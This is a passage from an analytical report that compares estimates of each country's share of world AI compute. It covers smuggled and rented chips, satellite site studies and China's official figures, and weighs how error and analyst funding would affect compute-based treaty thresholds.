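Both coverage rates are within the range that Pilz and colleagues give. Google, for example, says little about where it installs its TPUs, so the list probably omits many American chips. Chinese systems are also hard to find. The US Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's cluster data and told readers to treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds. The list could understate the amount of Chinese compute and still overstate China's share, if it misses a larger fraction of the compute elsewhere.

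| Estimate | Rule | Period | China's share | Smuggled chips | Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, ownership | Owner | To end of 2025 | Just over 5% | Excluded | Credited to the cloud company |
| Epoch AI, customs | Roughly location | Since 2022 | About 10% | Depends on what customs offices record | Credited to the host country |
| Pilz and colleagues | Location | To March 2025 | 15% | Included only if the system is on the list | Credited to the host country |

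Renting can't explain the differences between these estimates, because none of them includes rented foreign chips in China's total. Smuggling and the smaller Chinese chip makers could explain most of the gap between 5 and 10 per cent. The supercomputer figure is the least useful for a current count, because it covers few systems and predates most of the chips that now exist.

### How many chips smugglers bring in

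Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into mainland China through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Because nobody can count these chips directly, the paper estimates both the number that left lawful supply chains (diversion) and the number that dealers sold inside China (resale). In principle the two estimates should match, because a smuggled chip has to go through both steps.

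To estimate diversion, they listed allegations from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025. These covered about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases made up nearly nine tenths of the compute. In the first, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. In the second, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Neither allegation establishes how much hardware reached China. Prosecutors explicitly claim in the Supermicro indictment that $510 million worth of servers did, and Megaspeed's missing chips could be elsewhere.

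The researchers reduced the total to allow for false and overstated allegations, then divided it by the share of all smuggling that they thought had come to light. They put this detection rate at 25 per cent, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent, though a note in the same report gives the top of the range as 60 per cent. They had no direct evidence for the rate and drew partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The detection rate affects the result more than anything else in the calculation. If 130,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, the estimate for all smuggling would be 1.3 million at a detection rate of 10 per cent, 520,000 at 25 per cent and about 160,000 at 80 per cent.

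The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells in a year. Journalists had found dozens of dealers in 2024, so the researchers assumed between 38 and 150 for that year and widened the range for 2025. For sales per dealer, they generally used 204 to 12,000 chips a year, a range from an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The wide range of sales per dealer gives the estimate a long upper tail, since a few very large dealers could account for most of the trade.

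| Evidence | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI combined the diversion and resale estimates by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on diversion because indictments give definite quantities. Averaging narrows the interval, since a very low draw for diversion rarely coincides with a very low draw for resale. That is reasonable if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, but both rely partly on the same press investigations, so the lower limit of 290,000 may be too high.

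The estimates can also change abruptly. After the Supermicro indictment became public, the ChinaTalk simulation's estimate of smuggling in 2025 rose by 30 per cent, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

Smuggled chips are already in the world total, so crediting them to China changes only countries' shares of it. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips raises China's share in the ownership data from about 5.5 per cent to 9 per cent, and the ends of the estimate's interval give 7 and 14 per cent.

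#### The gap between Malaysian and Chinese trade records

Trade statistics provide some evidence that doesn't depend on detection rates. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

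Smuggling would produce a gap like this, because someone who ships controlled chips out of Malaysia has good reason to misdescribe the goods or their destination. The importer has less reason to lie, since selling such chips is legal in China. The $3.2 billion difference would be about 180,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents if a dollar bought as much compute as it did in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases.

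Ordinary trade could also explain part of the gap. Customs offices tend to record imports by country of origin and exports by the last destination known when the goods leave. If a Malaysian company lawfully sells servers to a dealer in Singapore, who later resells them to China, Malaysia may record an export to Singapore while China records an import from Malaysia. Some of the $3.2 billion may also be servers without AI chips. And if some of the chips came from Megaspeed's Malaysian sites, they are already in Epoch AI's estimate, so adding the two figures would count those chips twice.

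*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) suggests a higher total, reporting that SemiAnalysis's data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ending up in China. If this is the power the servers draw, Epoch AI's conversion rates give about 1 million H100-equivalents if all the chips are older Hoppers, or 1.8 million if all are B200s. The two estimates are hard to compare because they use different units and cover different periods. Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025 and the SemiAnalysis article appeared in December 2026, so another year of smuggling could explain much of the difference.

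### Adding the chips that China rents

ChinaTalk tried to count all the compute that Chinese organisations can use, wherever it is. Its supply-side estimate adds up four sources.

| Source | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
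| Remote access to chips abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

These components allow the rules to be compared within a single dataset. Legal purchases and Chinese-made chips give China about 7 per cent of the world total of 20 million. Adding smuggled chips raises its share to 9 per cent, the figure under a location rule. Adding remote access raises it to 14 per cent, the figure under a use rule. An ownership rule would give a share between 9 and 14 per cent, because Chinese companies such as Tencent and Alibaba own some of the foreign clusters and rent others.

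Remote access is the largest component and has the weakest evidence. ChinaTalk estimated the size of known clusters from tender documents and press reports, then multiplied the result to allow for unknown ones. It asked the four major American cloud companies how much of their compute served Chinese firms, but none would answer. A treaty that counted chips by the country of the firm using them would need that information from the companies, perhaps by requiring them to identify large customers.

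Delays in sending data over long distances seem unlikely to stop Chinese companies from training large models on rented foreign chips, though ChinaTalk suggests they probably do. During training, the chips exchange most of their data with each other inside the data centre, and the developer only has to get the training data there beforehand. Fortune (2025) recounts a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build models there and take them home. If the report is accurate, distance was only an inconvenience for them.

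The conversion to H100-equivalents affects China more than most countries. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese buyers acquired about 1.5 million H20s, which count as 224,000 H100-equivalents. But the H20 has a lot of fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for running finished models. If a treaty counted each H20 as one H100, China's total would rise by nearly 1.3 million H100-equivalents, more than ChinaTalk's estimate for remote access.

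#### The demand-side estimate

Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, worked from demand, estimating how much compute China would need to train its models and serve their users. His estimate also came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. According to ChinaTalk, the two analysts worked independently and compared results only when they had finished.

Methods this different could easily have produced answers that differed by a factor of three, so the agreement is some evidence against a very large mistake. It is much weaker evidence that 2.8 million is right to within, say, 20 per cent. If the demand-side estimate has error margins similar to the supply-side ones, two sound estimates would land within 5 per cent of each other only about one time in ten, so the close match was probably partly luck. ChinaTalk is confident that the figure is within an order of magnitude but would be "shocked"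 if it were accurate far beyond that.

A demand-side estimate can detect chips in use but not chips in a warehouse, unless the analyst assumes some idle capacity. It also can't show where the chips are or who owns them, so it would be of little help under a rule based on location or ownership.

### What the study of a single site adds

National totals come mostly from sales and trade figures, while a site study starts with a particular building. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes satellite images as independent verification, which is useful because public information on data centres is often incomplete.

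In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They bought high-resolution images and counted the cooling units on each building. Computers turn almost all their electricity into heat, so the size and number of cooling units indicate how much power the equipment inside can use. One zone had so few cooling towers that the researchers ruled out powerful AI chips there. Four other buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

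The images also suggested which buildings were running. Water vapour rises from working cooling towers, and moving fans leave coloured traces in some satellite images because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the evidence for each building and also mentions parked cars. By August 2026, three of the four buildings appeared to be operating.

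Satellite images don't show which chips are inside the buildings. The researchers assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the mix of chips it was selling about four months before the building opened, using Epoch AI's own sales estimates. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The range is this wide even though the site is one of the best-documented AI sites in China. The study can't independently check the sales estimates, because its chip mix comes from them. It can only show that they are plausible, since the site would have used 11 per cent of all the 910Cs that Huawei had sold.

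Site studies can show which country chips are in and whether they are running, which sales figures can't. Epoch AI expected the fourth building at Horinger to start operating in late December 2026 and raise the site's total to 104,000 chips. Until then, a rule that counted all installed chips might give a figure 28 per cent higher than one that counted only working chips. But analysts can't identify a site's customers from its cooling towers. Horinger probably serves many users, so its chips might not all count as Chinese under a rule based on who uses them.

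Site studies also help check large claims. After a broad search, Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese sites that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, which has about 7 per cent of the compute of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. ChinaTalk's figures imply that China holds about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, 22 times Horinger's total. Most of that compute must be spread over many smaller sites, and it would take a long time to find them all.

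SemiAnalysis has attempted a much broader survey. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) says that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. The firm tracks more than 1,000 Chinese facilities totalling over 24 gigawatts, and its figures imply that China has about 22 per cent of the data-centre power it tracks worldwide.

That is well above every estimate of China's compute share, and the gap probably reflects the choice of measure more than hidden chips. Many data centres run websites and office software, and Chinese AI chips need more electricity for the same work. Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt of computing equipment, while the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about 860. A treaty that measured compute by electrical power would therefore overstate China's share.

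### Purchasing records and CSET's supply-chain data

C4ADS searched documents for individual chip purchases and shipments. Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026 showed that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. Southeast Asian trade data showed 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. These amounts are tiny compared with the billions of dollars in the Supermicro and Megaspeed allegations, and C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. Analysts can use such records to prove that a route exists and identify a buyer, but to estimate a national total they must assume how much trade leaves no public record.

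The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, mostly studies how chips are made and who controls each step. Its public supply-chain data divide production into stages, such as design, manufacturing equipment and packaging, and show which countries and companies supply each one. CSET's researchers have also searched Chinese military purchasing records for AI chips, which gives evidence of where some chips end up.

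CSET does not appear to publish an estimate of each country's total compute, so it has no figure for a treaty body to average with Epoch AI's. Its knowledge would be more useful for testing the assumptions behind other groups' estimates, for example about how many chips Chinese factories can make, or whether packaging will stay concentrated in Taiwan. If packaging spread to more countries, the customs method would become harder to use. (Pilz was at Georgetown when the supercomputer paper appeared, but the paper doesn't name CSET as an affiliation.)

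### China's official figures

The Chinese government's figures for "intelligent computing capacity" are the obvious self-report to compare with these estimates. The table converts them to H100 equivalents using the chip's rated speeds for 16-bit and 8-bit operations.

| Date | Official capacity, EFLOPS | H100-equivalents if 16-bit | H100-equivalents if 8-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.8 million | 0.4 million |
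| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million | 0.8 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 million | 1.1 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.6 million | 1.3 million |

The June 2025 figure refers to 16-bit operations, according to *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025). The December figure comes from a speech on a government website, which a reader quoted in a comment on ChinaTalk's article. If the December figure also refers to 16-bit operations, it is about 10 per cent below the 1.8 million H100-equivalents in China implied by ChinaTalk's figures. That would be a surprisingly close match, given how uncertain the smuggling estimate is. If it refers to 8-bit operations, it is less than half of ChinaTalk's total.

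Some figures use a format other than 16-bit. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) gives China's 2025 target for national computing capacity as 300 EFLOPS of 32-bit operations. Speed usually doubles each time the number of bits halves, so the target would be about 600 EFLOPS at 16 bits and 1,200 at 8 bits. Comparing 300 directly with 788 would make China look much further ahead of its target than it was. The target also covers general computing, while the later totals cover only "intelligent" computing.

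The official series also has a strange jump in the second half of 2025, when reported capacity doubled, adding about 800,000 H100-equivalents at 16 bits. That is roughly 80 per cent of what Epoch AI estimates Huawei sold and smugglers brought in over the entire year. The market research firm IDC had projected 1,037 EFLOPS for the end of 2025, about a third less than the government later reported. China may have installed chips unusually fast, or officials may have started to include systems they had previously left out. The speech and the conference that released the June figure may also have used different definitions.

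Combining an official figure with an outside estimate can give an impossible result if the two count different things. Tao pairs the official figure of 788 EFLOPS with Epoch AI's estimate that China held roughly 15 per cent of world compute. Together they imply that the world had only about 5.3 million H100-equivalents in mid-2025, but companies had already sold 6.7 million by the end of 2024.

The ministry's total is presumably closest to a location count, because officials can survey data centres in China more easily than rented chips in Johor. It may include smuggled chips, which their operators have more reason to hide from Washington than from Beijing. Officials may also want a high figure, since the industry ministry aims to reach 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030, according to Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*. If the ministry published how many chips of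 each model it counted and where they are, outsiders could convert the total into any unit and compare it with their own counts, but rivals would also learn much more than they do from a single number.

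## Shared errors, and when an error would change the result

Several groups estimate national compute, so a treaty body could average their figures, as OPEC does with its secondary sources. Averaging helps most when the estimators' mistakes are unrelated, and the argument from OPEC's example relies on this being the case. It also relies on the remaining error being too small to change the treaty body's decision. Whether the error is that small depends partly on the estimates and partly on where the treaty sets its threshold.

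### What averaging can remove

Suppose *n* estimators each publish a figure, and their errors all have the same standard deviation *s*, which is the typical size of an error. Let *r* be the correlation between any two estimators' errors. If *r* = 0, knowing one estimator's error doesn't help in guessing another's, and if *r* = 1, they all make the same error.

The variance of the sum of the figures has *n* terms of *s*², one for each estimator, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *rs*², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

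*s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

Adding estimators shrinks only the second term, so the typical error of the average never falls below *s*√*r*. The table shows the effect for seven sources, the number on OPEC's list in 2024.

| Correlation | Typical error, seven sources | Typical error, unlimited sources | Number of independent sources that would do as well as the seven |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.38*s* | 0 | 7 |
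| 0.3 | 0.63*s* | 0.55*s* | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.81*s* | 0.77*s* | 1.5 |
| 1 | *s* | *s* | 1 |

Correlated errors also make the estimates look more accurate than they are, because estimators who share mistakes disagree less. At *r* = 0.6, seven estimates would typically differ from their average by about 0.63*s*. A reader who assumed they were independent would divide that by √7 and conclude that the average had a typical error of 0.24*s*, when the real figure is more than three times as large.

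Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all the estimators share. If each figure equals the truth plus the same bias *b* plus the estimator's own error, the sum of *n* figures includes *b* *n* times, and dividing by *n* leaves *b*. For example, if all of OPEC's sources mistake a tanker of condensate for crude, their average is too high by the whole cargo. The bias doesn't change the gaps between the figures either, so comparing the sources with each other can't reveal it.

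### How much the oil estimators overlap

OPEC's secondary sources had many opportunities to make the same mistakes. Mollet and Al Muhanna, who interviewed them, described "something of an echo chamber". Analysts at the EIA talked to other sources before publishing. Those at IHS Markit typically spoke to several organisations, including news agencies outside OPEC's list. The IEA usually recruited its analysts from price-reporting agencies such as Platts and Argus. After publication, each estimator could see many of the others' figures and adjust its own for later months.

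The sources' estimates of OPEC's total output in 2016 still differed by as much as 1.5 million barrels a day, so they had not simply converged. That gap shows that each source had sizeable errors or definitions of its own, but it can't show how large their shared errors were. The correlation between their errors probably also varies a lot by country. It must be close to 1 for Saudi Arabia if most sources start from the kingdom's own reports, in which case eight estimates provide little more information than one self-report.

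Consulting colleagues can improve an estimate. An analyst who learns from a colleague that a port was closed for a week will produce a better estimate, even if it is now closer to everyone else's. If consultation halved each estimator's typical error but raised the correlation between their errors from 0 to 0.6, the average of seven estimates would be about as accurate as before. Consultation does harm when it brings estimates closer together without giving the estimators any new information.

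### How much the compute analysts overlap

Compute analysts borrow from each other more openly. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's prices for several Nvidia products, including about $24,000 for an H100 and $3.2 million to $3.5 million for a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. Another of its H100 prices comes from the Financial Times, which was quoting SemiAnalysis, so both citations rely on the same firm. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says it relies significantly on research that analysts share publicly, and advises against treating its data as a substitute for the research they sell.

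For example, SemiAnalysis's estimate of Huawei's output in 2025 comes to about 550,000 H100-equivalents, Bernstein's to 390,000 and Epoch AI's to 530,000, for a mean of 490,000. Because Epoch AI follows SemiAnalysis closely on Huawei, SemiAnalysis has nearly two thirds of the weight in that mean rather than one third. Averaging only the two original estimates, SemiAnalysis's and Bernstein's, gives 470,000.

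ChinaTalk in turn took its counts of Huawei chips and legally imported chips from Epoch AI. These chips make up about 1.16 million of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute, or 41 per cent. ChinaTalk also used Epoch AI's world total to calculate China's share. Agreement between the two on these figures is therefore not evidence that either is right.

The estimates of smuggling are even more closely related. Grunewald and Fist, of CNAS, estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024. ChinaTalk adopted that figure and ran a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch AI modelled the resale side of its estimate on the CNAS work, and thanked Grunewald, Fist and ChinaTalk's analyst for feedback. For the two years combined, ChinaTalk estimated 378,000 chips and Epoch AI estimated 466,000. CSET's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites "one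 estimate" of over 450,000 for the same period, which is probably Epoch AI's. Someone collecting figures could easily count these as four independent sources, although they are closer to one and a half.

Some of the evidence is independent. Juniewicz's comparison of Malaysian and Chinese trade records doesn't depend on how many smugglers get caught, and customs data and Nvidia's accounts contain different errors. Estimates made by one organisation using two methods may therefore be more independent than estimates made by two organisations using the same method. A Federal Reserve chart that uses Epoch AI's data adds no new evidence.

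Correlated errors also matter within a single estimate. To model dealers' sales of smuggled chips in 2025, Epoch AI split the year into the months before, during and after the US ban on H20 exports. If it had drawn each period's random error separately, high and low draws would often have offset each other. With three equal periods, the range for the year would have been about 42 per cent narrower than if the errors had moved together. Epoch AI avoided most of this narrowing by applying one random shock to all three periods, since anything it misjudged about the market in spring was probably still wrong in autumn.

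### Mean, median and trimmed mean

A treaty would also have to state how to combine the estimates. The mean gives every source equal weight. The median is the middle figure, and a trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest before averaging the rest. The choice matters most when one source is far from the others, as with Huawei's Ascend 910B chip in 2024. SemiAnalysis and Bernstein each put output at 450,000 chips and the Chinese news site 36kr reported about 400,000, but the Financial Times gave only 200,000. The mean is 375,000, which is lower than three of the four figures. The median and trimmed mean are both 425,000.

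In a close count, this choice could determine whether a treaty takes effect. Suppose seven sources put China's share of world compute at 8.5, 9, 9.5, 9.5, 10, 10.5 and 17 per cent, every other country has ratified, and the threshold is 90 per cent.

| Rule | China's share | Everyone else's share | Treaty in force? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 10.6% | 89.4% | No |
| Median | 9.5% | 90.5% | Yes |
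| Trimmed mean | 9.7% | 90.3% | Yes |

Using the median instead of the mean makes manipulation harder. If one source raises its figure from 17 to 24 per cent, the mean rises by one percentage point and the median doesn't change. A government hoping to influence the count would have to persuade several sources instead of one.

But the outlier may be right. The source at 17 per cent could be the only one to have found a large group of hidden data centres, and the median would not reflect them until other sources found them too. Copying between sources makes this worse, because three versions of one estimate can determine the median even if two separate estimates disagree with it.

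None of these rules helps much when there are very few sources. Epoch AI first estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, while a Morgan Stanley forecast from early 2025 fitted well with the 1.4 million that Amazon later announced. Any rule that weighted the two equally would have given about 1.95 million, which is nearly 40 per cent too high.

The median can also shift sharply when the sources use different definitions. Suppose four of seven sources count the chips China rents abroad and put its share at 14 per cent, while the other three exclude them and put it at 9. The median is 14, but it drops to 9 if one of the four switches to the other definition. The mean falls only from 11.9 to 11.1, but it is wrong under both definitions, as with Nigeria's condensate.

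When the sources' errors follow a bell curve and are independent, the median of seven figures has a typical error about a fifth larger than the mean's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the difference falls to about 2 per cent, because most of the error is common to all seven figures and neither the median nor the mean can remove it. Since compute analysts' work overlaps so much, a treaty body would lose little accuracy by using the median instead of the mean.

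### Which countries each threshold depends on

Suppose the United States holds 72 per cent of world compute, China 10 per cent and all other countries 18 per cent, roughly the shares in Epoch AI's customs data. A country can bring the treaty into force alone if its share reaches the threshold, and can block it alone if the combined share of all other countries falls short.

| Threshold | What the ratifiers need |
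| --- | --- |
| 25% | The United States, or China with most of the other countries' compute |
| 50% | The United States |
| Two thirds | The United States |
| 75% | The United States and 3 more points |
| 85% | The United States and 13 more points |
| 90% | Everyone except China, with nothing to spare |
| 95% | The United States, China and 13 of the other countries' 18 points |

At any threshold above 28 per cent and up to 72 per cent, the treaty takes effect if and only if the United States ratifies it. The estimates could be badly wrong without changing this. But a drafter who wanted that result could name the United States in the treaty instead of relying on chip counts.

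Smaller holders start to matter at 75 per cent. The United States still has a veto, because the rest of the world has only 28 per cent, but it needs partners with another 3 points. These could come from China, or from other countries that together hold a sixth of the compute outside the United States and China. Those countries are hard to weigh individually, because Epoch AI's ownership data put many of their companies in an "Other" category. Government-backed projects outside the United States made up about 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but companies seem to own most of those chips. An error of half a point could double or halve a small country's weight, though it would hardly matter for the United States.

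With a 90 per cent threshold, a small difference in China's share determines whether the other countries can proceed without it. If China holds 9 per cent, the others hold 91 and the treaty can take effect, but if it holds 11, they hold only 89 and China has a veto.

Oil estimates don't clearly meet the requirement that errors be small relative to what is being decided. Iraq accepted a cut for 2017 of 4.6 per cent of its estimated output, about the same percentage as the gap between the highest and lowest estimates of OPEC's total output in 2016. OPEC can correct a wrong monthly estimate later, but if a count brings a treaty into force, states may have started to dismantle or register equipment before the count is revised.

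### Errors in a total and errors in a share

Shares can be more accurate than the totals used to calculate them, which helps a treaty body. If an analyst overestimates every country's compute by 20 per cent, the world total is also 20 per cent too high, so each country's share stays the same.

More generally, let *p* be the ratifiers' true share, and suppose that an analyst overstates their compute by a fraction *e* and everyone else's by a fraction *f*. For small errors, the ratifiers' share is then too high by about

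*p*(1 − *p*)(*e* − *f*)

Only the difference between the two errors affects the share, and because *p*(1 − *p*) is never more than a quarter, the share is off by at most about a quarter of that difference. If the ratifiers hold 72 per cent of compute and the analyst overstates theirs by 10 per cent while getting everyone else's right, their estimated share is only about 2 points too high.

Epoch AI appears to have undercounted Nvidia's Blackwell chips by 460,000, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Adding them would raise the world total for the end of 2025 from 20 million to 21.2 million H100-equivalents, an increase of 6 per cent. China's share in the ownership data would fall only from 5.5 to 5.2 per cent.

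Epoch AI makes a related point about comparing companies. Suppose company A owns 30 per cent of Nvidia's chips and company B owns 25 per cent, but Nvidia's total could be anywhere from 8 million to 12 million. Company A then has between 2.4 million and 3.6 million chips, and company B has between 2 million and 3 million. The ranges overlap, but A has more chips whatever the total is. Anyone who read the ranges separately would think the ranking was much less certain than it is.

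Crediting chips to the wrong country creates an error that doesn't cancel out, because it raises one country's share and lowers another's by the same amount. Epoch AI's median estimate of chips smuggled into China is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about 3 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025. If China had not ratified and an analyst credited all of those chips to countries that had, the ratifiers' share would be about 3 percentage points too high. A treaty body should therefore worry more about where the chips went than about the price of a B300.

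### Old figures in a fast-growing market

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, or grew by almost 10 per cent a month. The widest gap among the oil estimates in 2016 was 4.5 per cent. At its 2025 rate, the stock of AI compute grows by that much in about two weeks.

Some delay is unavoidable when analysts work from quarterly accounts. Epoch AI mostly counts a chip once its vendor records delivery to the immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers and sells them on. An estimate can therefore omit recent sales while including chips that nobody has switched on.

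Old data give the right shares only if every country's stock grows at the same rate, and the US stock has been growing faster than the others. 何 reports that the United States took 78 per cent of the compute added in the first half of 2026, compared with 72 per cent of the compute added since 2022. If the longer period also ended in June, and sales grew 2.5-fold a year, the US share at the end of 2025 was about 68 per cent, so a count six months old would be about 4 points too low.

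The effect of a threshold can change just as quickly. If the United States kept taking 78 per cent of new compute, its share would rise from 72 to 75 per cent by the time the world stock had doubled, which would take about nine months at recent rates. Under a 75 per cent threshold, the United States would need partners in mid-2026 but might be able to act alone by the spring of 2027, without any change to the treaty.

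Mixing figures from different dates can do even more damage. Suppose the United States is the only ratifier, and the count uses its current compute but three-month-old figures for everyone else. If every country's stock triples each year, the old figures are 24 per cent too low, and the US share appears to be 77 per cent instead of 72. The treaty would then seem to have passed a 75 per cent threshold because some countries' data arrived late. Using the same date for every country's figures would prevent this, even if it meant using older data for countries that report quickly.

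A fixed date doesn't keep the weights current, though. With the stock tripling, the count would omit two thirds of the world's chips a year later.

### Thresholds that present estimates could support

A threshold of 50 per cent is safe with present data. The United States is estimated to hold 72 per cent of world compute, so its true share would be less than half only if analysts had overstated its compute relative to everyone else's by a factor of more than 2.5. There is no evidence in the record of an error that large.

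A two-thirds threshold is probably safe as well. The overstatement would have to be about 29 per cent to change the result, and the US share exceeds two thirds in the customs data, the ownership data and the supercomputer list compiled by Pilz and colleagues. The margin was smaller at the end of 2025 if the US share was then only 68 per cent. Even then, an error would change the result only if the United States ratified with almost no other country, because a few small partners would restore the margin.

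The US share of world compute is too close to 75 per cent for present estimates to show whether the United States could meet a threshold at that level alone. It could if the true ratio of US compute to everyone else's were 17 per cent higher than estimated. Whether the rule counts compute by owner or by location matters as much as the data, because American companies own at least 78 per cent of world compute while only about 72 per cent is in the country. The estimates would still be good enough if the ratifiers' total were well clear of the threshold. If the errors in the ratifiers' and other countries' compute differed by 20 per cent, the ratifiers' share could be wrong by nearly 4 points. That is a cautious assumption, since 20 per cent is about as large as Epoch AI's plausible error in the world total. A count above about 79 per cent or below about 71 per cent would therefore be fairly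 convincing, and anything in between would be open to dispute.

If China stayed out and everyone else joined, present estimates could not show whether a 90 per cent threshold had been met. At the end of 2025, China had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents from Huawei and legal imports, out of a world total of 20 million. It would have passed 10 per cent if smugglers had brought in more than 900,000. Epoch AI's interval for smuggling implies a chance of a little over one in four that they did, if the uncertainty is lognormal (a bell curve on a multiplicative scale). Adding ChinaTalk's figures for the smaller Chinese chip makers raises the chance to about 44 per cent. If the rule instead counted chips by who uses them, China would have 14 per cent by ChinaTalk's median estimate, which would give it a clear veto.

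These probabilities are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) reports using "some guesswork" to set the uncertainty of its inputs, and the detection rate used in the smuggling estimate is largely a guess.

A single stockpile could also change the result. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong are about 1.5 per cent of a world stock of 40 million H100-equivalents, so counting them as China's would raise a 9 per cent share to 10.5 per cent. Ordinary purchases matter far less. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that several big Chinese internet companies had each obtained roughly 10,000 H200s in recent months, about a sixtieth of the stockpile.

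These estimates are poorly suited to absolute compute thresholds, whatever their level. If a treaty took effect once its members held 15 million H100-equivalents, errors in the total would no longer cancel. Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025 allow a world total between about 16 million and 24.5 million. A stock that triples every year takes nearly five months to grow from the low figure to the high one, so two careful analysts could disagree by that long about when the treaty took effect.

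## Who pays the AI compute analysts, and who would trust them

A government can reject a sound estimate because it distrusts the people who made it. When OPEC dropped the IEA as a secondary source, delegates complained about the agency's climate policy and its director's remarks, which were unrelated to how it counted barrels. AI compute analysts would face similar objections. Epoch AI gets nearly all its large donations from one funder, SemiAnalysis sells research to investors and chip companies, and CSET advises the US government on competition with China.

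### Three meanings of "neutral"

"Neutral" can mean that an estimator gains nothing from a higher or lower figure. It can also mean that others can check the method by recalculating the figure from published evidence, or that the parties accept the estimator and keep using its figures even when they dislike them.

An estimator can pass any one of these tests and fail the others. A statistician in Uruguay who owns no chip shares has no stake in how much compute China holds, but she has no published method and no government has asked for her estimate. OPEC's members accept all eight of their secondary sources, although these firms sell information to the oil industry and outsiders can't reproduce most of their estimates. Anyone can rerun Epoch AI's code for counting Nvidia's chips, but Epoch AI also works for AI companies, and no treaty gives its figures legal force.

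An estimator can choose to publish its code or sell the shares it owns, but only the parties can decide whether to accept it. OPEC's members seem content with firms that have commercial interests, provided those interests don't line up with any one member's.

### Epoch AI's donors and clients

Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists donations of $70,000 or more. Those with stated amounts total about $50 million since June 2022, and 96 per cent of that came from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its October 2026 grant alone was $22.7 million. In March it gave another $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres.

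Coefficient Giving doesn't sell chips, and it has no obvious reason to want a high or low figure for any country. But it has long worried about the dangers of advanced AI, and a government opposed to an AI treaty could hold that against Epoch AI. A donor this large may also influence an organisation without asking for anything, because the staff know that next year's budget depends on it.

Epoch AI also has contracts with the companies it studies. Since 2024 it has worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, mostly on testing AI models. Other clients include the EU's AI Office, the British government, and the investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia. Epoch AI's funding page lists amounts for most donations but not for this work, so outsiders can't tell how much of its income comes from companies. Google is perhaps the most awkward client, because Epoch AI has to estimate Google's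 TPU purchases from thin evidence, though none of the projects listed for Google involves counting chips.

Some of Epoch AI's work stays private. Clients can pay it to monitor data centres, including sites that aren't yet in its database, according to its *Work with our experts*. Epoch AI says in *What is Epoch?* that it wrote private reports for two earlier clients but published the data it had collected. It says it prefers work that it can release and makes exceptions for some government consulting. A treaty party might reasonably ask whether Epoch AI has left chips it knows about out of the public count because a client paid for the information.

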